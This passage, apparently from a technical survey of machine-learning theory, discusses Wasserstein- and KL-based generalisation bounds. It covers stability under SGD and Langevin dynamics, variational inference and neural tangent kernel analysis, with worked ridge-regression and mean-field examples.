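On the two-weight grid, Beck and colleagues found that the KL bound was tighter for wide Gaussians, while the transport bounds stayed finite and informative for narrow ones. In a second experiment, they used recordings of pen movements from people writing the digits 3 and 5. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the data, froze it, and bounded the error of a linear classifier that takes the network's features as input. The prior was a Gaussian centred on weights learned from that 40%. The posterior was the same Gaussian, shifted a fraction t of the way towards weights learned from separate training data. The KL bound was tighter for t below 0.8, and the transport bounds were tighter for larger t.

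They attribute the crossover to the KL divergence growing like t² while Wasserstein distances grow like t. A bound based on squared W₂ would not benefit from this difference, since the KL divergence between two Gaussians that both have variance σ² in every direction equals W₂²/(2σ²).

It is also unclear whether the theorem covers most of the transport bounds in this comparison. They rely on the VC dimension, which suggests that the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With that loss, the training error jumps whenever the decision boundary crosses an example, so the regularity condition fails for any cost that goes to zero as the distance does. Total variation does not have this problem because its cost is the same for every move.

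A third experiment, on income data, used 200 linear classifiers as the predictors. None of the three experiments bounds the error of a neural network trained end to end.

### Replacing one training example

A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one of its training examples hardly changes the result. Let S be a training set, and let S′ be the same set with the example z replaced by a new example z′. Both examples come from the same distribution. The expected loss on z after training on S therefore equals the expected loss on z′ after training on S′. So the expected gap is the expected amount by which including z′ in the training set lowers the loss on z′. If the loss has Lipschitz constant G, then

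expected gap ≤ G × max W₁(q_S, q_{S′})

where q_S is the distribution of trained parameters for the dataset S, and the maximum is over all pairs of datasets that differ in one example. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use this inequality. It needs no prior, but it bounds the average gap over all possible training sets, not the gap for the one at hand.

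*Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) also bounds the generalisation error only in expectation. It notes that Markov's inequality can turn such bounds into guarantees for a single run, but this multiplies them by 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. An expected absolute gap of 0.01 then becomes a bound of 0.2 at 95% confidence and 10 at 99.9%.

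*An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (Zhang, Liu and Tao, 2018) uses a related quantity, the expected Wasserstein distance between the distribution of trained predictors and the same distribution when one training example is known. It concludes that the generalisation error of deep networks, meaning the gap between training and test error, falls exponentially to zero as the number of layers increases. However, a small gap does not imply a low test error, because a network whose layers lose all information about the input has no gap but predicts no better than chance.

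### How contraction limits the effect of one example

Suppose we train on S and S′ from the same start, with the same random choices, and let e_k be the distance between the two runs after k steps. If a step on identical data multiplies the distance by at most ρ, and the replaced example adds at most γ, then

e_{k+1} ≤ ρe_k + γ

If ρ = 1, the distance can grow by γ at every step, but if ρ < 1, it never exceeds γ/(1 − ρ).

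For a smooth loss with curvature of at least λ in every direction and a small learning rate η, ρ is 1 − ηλ. If the gradients on the old and new examples differ by at most B, then γ = ηB/n. The distance is therefore at most B/(λn), a bound that depends on neither the learning rate nor the number of steps.

Ridge regression shows both cases. It fits a linear model by minimising half the mean squared error plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Suppose 100 training examples all have input (1, 0) and label 1, and we replace one of them with an example whose input is (0, 1) and whose label is also 1. Both runs start with zero weights and follow gradient descent with tiny steps. Only the new example affects the second weight. That weight stays at 0 without the example, and with it reaches

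(1 − e^{−(1/n + λ)t}) / (1 + nλ)

at time t. The table gives the distance between the two runs, which is also the W₂ distance between the two point masses.

| t | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.091 |

Without the penalty, the distance grows until the second weight fits the new label exactly. With λ = 0.1, it levels off at 0.091, below the contraction bound of 0.14 (for B = √2). A drawback of the penalty is that the first weight settles at about 0.91 instead of 1.

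If we add Langevin noise at temperature 0.01, both final distributions are Gaussian. Their means are still 0.091 apart, and their standard deviations in the second direction are 0.316 and 0.302, so W₂ rises only to 0.092.

Squared error has no single Lipschitz constant over all weights, so W₁ does not directly bound its generalisation gap. Zhu and colleagues therefore train with one loss and measure the gap with a second loss that is Lipschitz.

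### Noise and non-convex losses

When the loss is not convex, two runs that start close together at the top of a ridge can descend into different valleys, so contraction fails. Noise can still make the distributions contract, because if every run keeps crossing between the valleys, the share of runs in each valley eventually stops depending on where they started.

Zhu and colleagues credit Tyler Farghly and Patrick Rebeschini with the first stability bounds that do not grow with training time for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics on non-convex losses. Farghly and Rebeschini's 2021 proof uses the contraction of Langevin dynamics in a Wasserstein distance.

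Zhu and colleagues obtain such bounds by a general three-step method. They first show that training contracts distances between distributions. They then find a Lyapunov function, a function of the weights that training lowers on average whenever it is large, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. Finally, they bound how much one training step changes when one example changes. For strongly convex losses, this method gives a bound of order 1/n, as in earlier work, but with a worse dependence on the curvature.

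For non-convex losses, the added noise only needs a finite variance and does not have to be Gaussian. The loss has to be dissipative, meaning that for some positive m and c

⟨∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ m‖θ − θ′‖² − c

The loss may then have many valleys in a bounded region, but it must rise steeply far away. Weight decay ensures this if the rest of the loss has a bounded gradient. Zhu and colleagues' examples include certain networks with one hidden layer.

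A bound that does not grow can still be too large to be useful. It is inversely proportional to the rate of contraction, which is very small at low temperatures when the distribution has to cross between valleys, because the crossing time grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature.

When no noise is added, the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for non-convex losses also stays finite over time. As the sample size n grows, however, this bound approaches a positive value that depends on how non-convex the loss is.

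### A stability bound for variational inference

Variational inference approximates a Bayesian posterior with a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight. The optimiser adjusts these means m and standard deviations σ directly, so we know the distribution at every step without estimating it from repeated runs.

Wei and Khardon (2025), in *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference*, compare the Gaussians from two datasets that differ in one example, using the same random choices for both. The formula for W₂ between Gaussians gives

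expected gap ≤ G E[W₂] ≤ G E[ ‖m − m′‖ + ‖σ − σ′‖ ]

They bound the expected difference between the two sets of parameters after T steps by

(1/n) Σ_t α_t E[Δ_t] × (ρ_{t+1} ρ_{t+2} … ρ_T)

Here α_t is the learning rate, Δ_t is the distance between the gradients on the old and new examples, and ρ_t is the largest factor by which step t can increase the distance between two runs. This is the earlier recursion with a factor that varies from step to step. Without contraction, the bound keeps growing during training, although it falls as 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset.

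Wei and Khardon tested their approach on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They report a non-vacuous bound in three of four settings. The exception had random labels on half the data and no data augmentation. In all four settings the bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds they tried.

These numbers come from a companion bound based on total variation and the KL divergence, not from the W₂ bound. For the W₂ bound, they left out G because it was hard to evaluate, and they used the result only to compare two training objectives. The experiment therefore does not show that the W₂ bound is non-vacuous.

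The non-vacuous numbers also depend on an estimate of ρ_t. It is defined over all pairs of parameter values, but Wei and Khardon measured it on pairs of networks with different random starts, adding four standard deviations to the average as a safety margin. Such networks are far apart, so one step changes the distance between them by only a small fraction. Two runs that differ in one training example start at the same point, and while they are close, the distance between them may grow by a larger factor per step.

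### Staying close to the initial distribution

In the kernel regime described earlier, a wide network can fit its data while its weights barely move. Zixiang Chen, Yuan Cao, Quanquan Gu and Tong Zhang showed in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) that the network can still behave like a kernel method when noise and weight decay keep every weight moving. This requires the distribution of neurons, rather than each neuron, to stay close to its initial state.

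One analysis considers an infinitely wide two-layer network whose output is multiplied by a large factor α. Training minimises the loss plus λ KL(q‖q_0), where q is the distribution of neurons and q_0, their initial distribution, is a standard Gaussian. The Wasserstein gradient flow of the KL penalty consists of weight decay and Gaussian noise.

In the simplest case, each neuron is a single number x, the output is α times their average m, and the loss is (αm − 3)². The velocity field is

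v(x) = −2α(αm − 3) − λx − λ∇log q(x)

The standard deviation stays at 1 because the noise balances the weight decay. The mean settles at 6α/(2α² + λ), which is also the W₂ distance from q_0. The table uses λ = 1.

| α | Final output | W₂ from the start | Root mean square displacement of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 0.30 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 1.41 |

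Each neuron eventually forgets its initial value, so its typical displacement never falls below √2. The W₂ distance falls roughly like 1/α.

In a nonlinear network, a small W₂ keeps the neural tangent kernel nearly constant. Each entry of the kernel is an average over neurons, so if the quantity being averaged is a Lipschitz function of a neuron's weights, moving the distribution a short W₂ distance changes the entry only slightly. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue then stays positive, and the training loss falls exponentially to a level set by the penalty. This fast decay also limits how far the neurons move. The loss moves them at a speed proportional to α√loss but decays at a rate proportional to α², so the total movement it causes is of order 1/α.

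The generalisation bound uses the KL divergence, which also bounds W₂ when q_0 is a standard Gaussian: Talagrand's inequality gives W₂(q, q_0)² ≤ 2 KL(q‖q_0), with equality in the example. If neuron outputs are bounded, networks whose KL divergence from the initial distribution is at most r can match random labels only to order α√(r/n). Since r is of order 1/α², the factor α cancels, and the bound on the generalisation gap is of order 1/√n.

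The theorem requires a large α and a kernel with no zero eigenvalues, and it describes networks whose features hardly change during training. It gives no numerical bound for a real network. Measuring W₂ in a finite network would not reliably test whether the theorem applies, because after long noisy training the initial and final neurons are like two independent samples. For 1,000 neurons with 784 standard Gaussian weights each, the W₂ distance between two such samples is more than 35, even if the underlying distribution has not moved.
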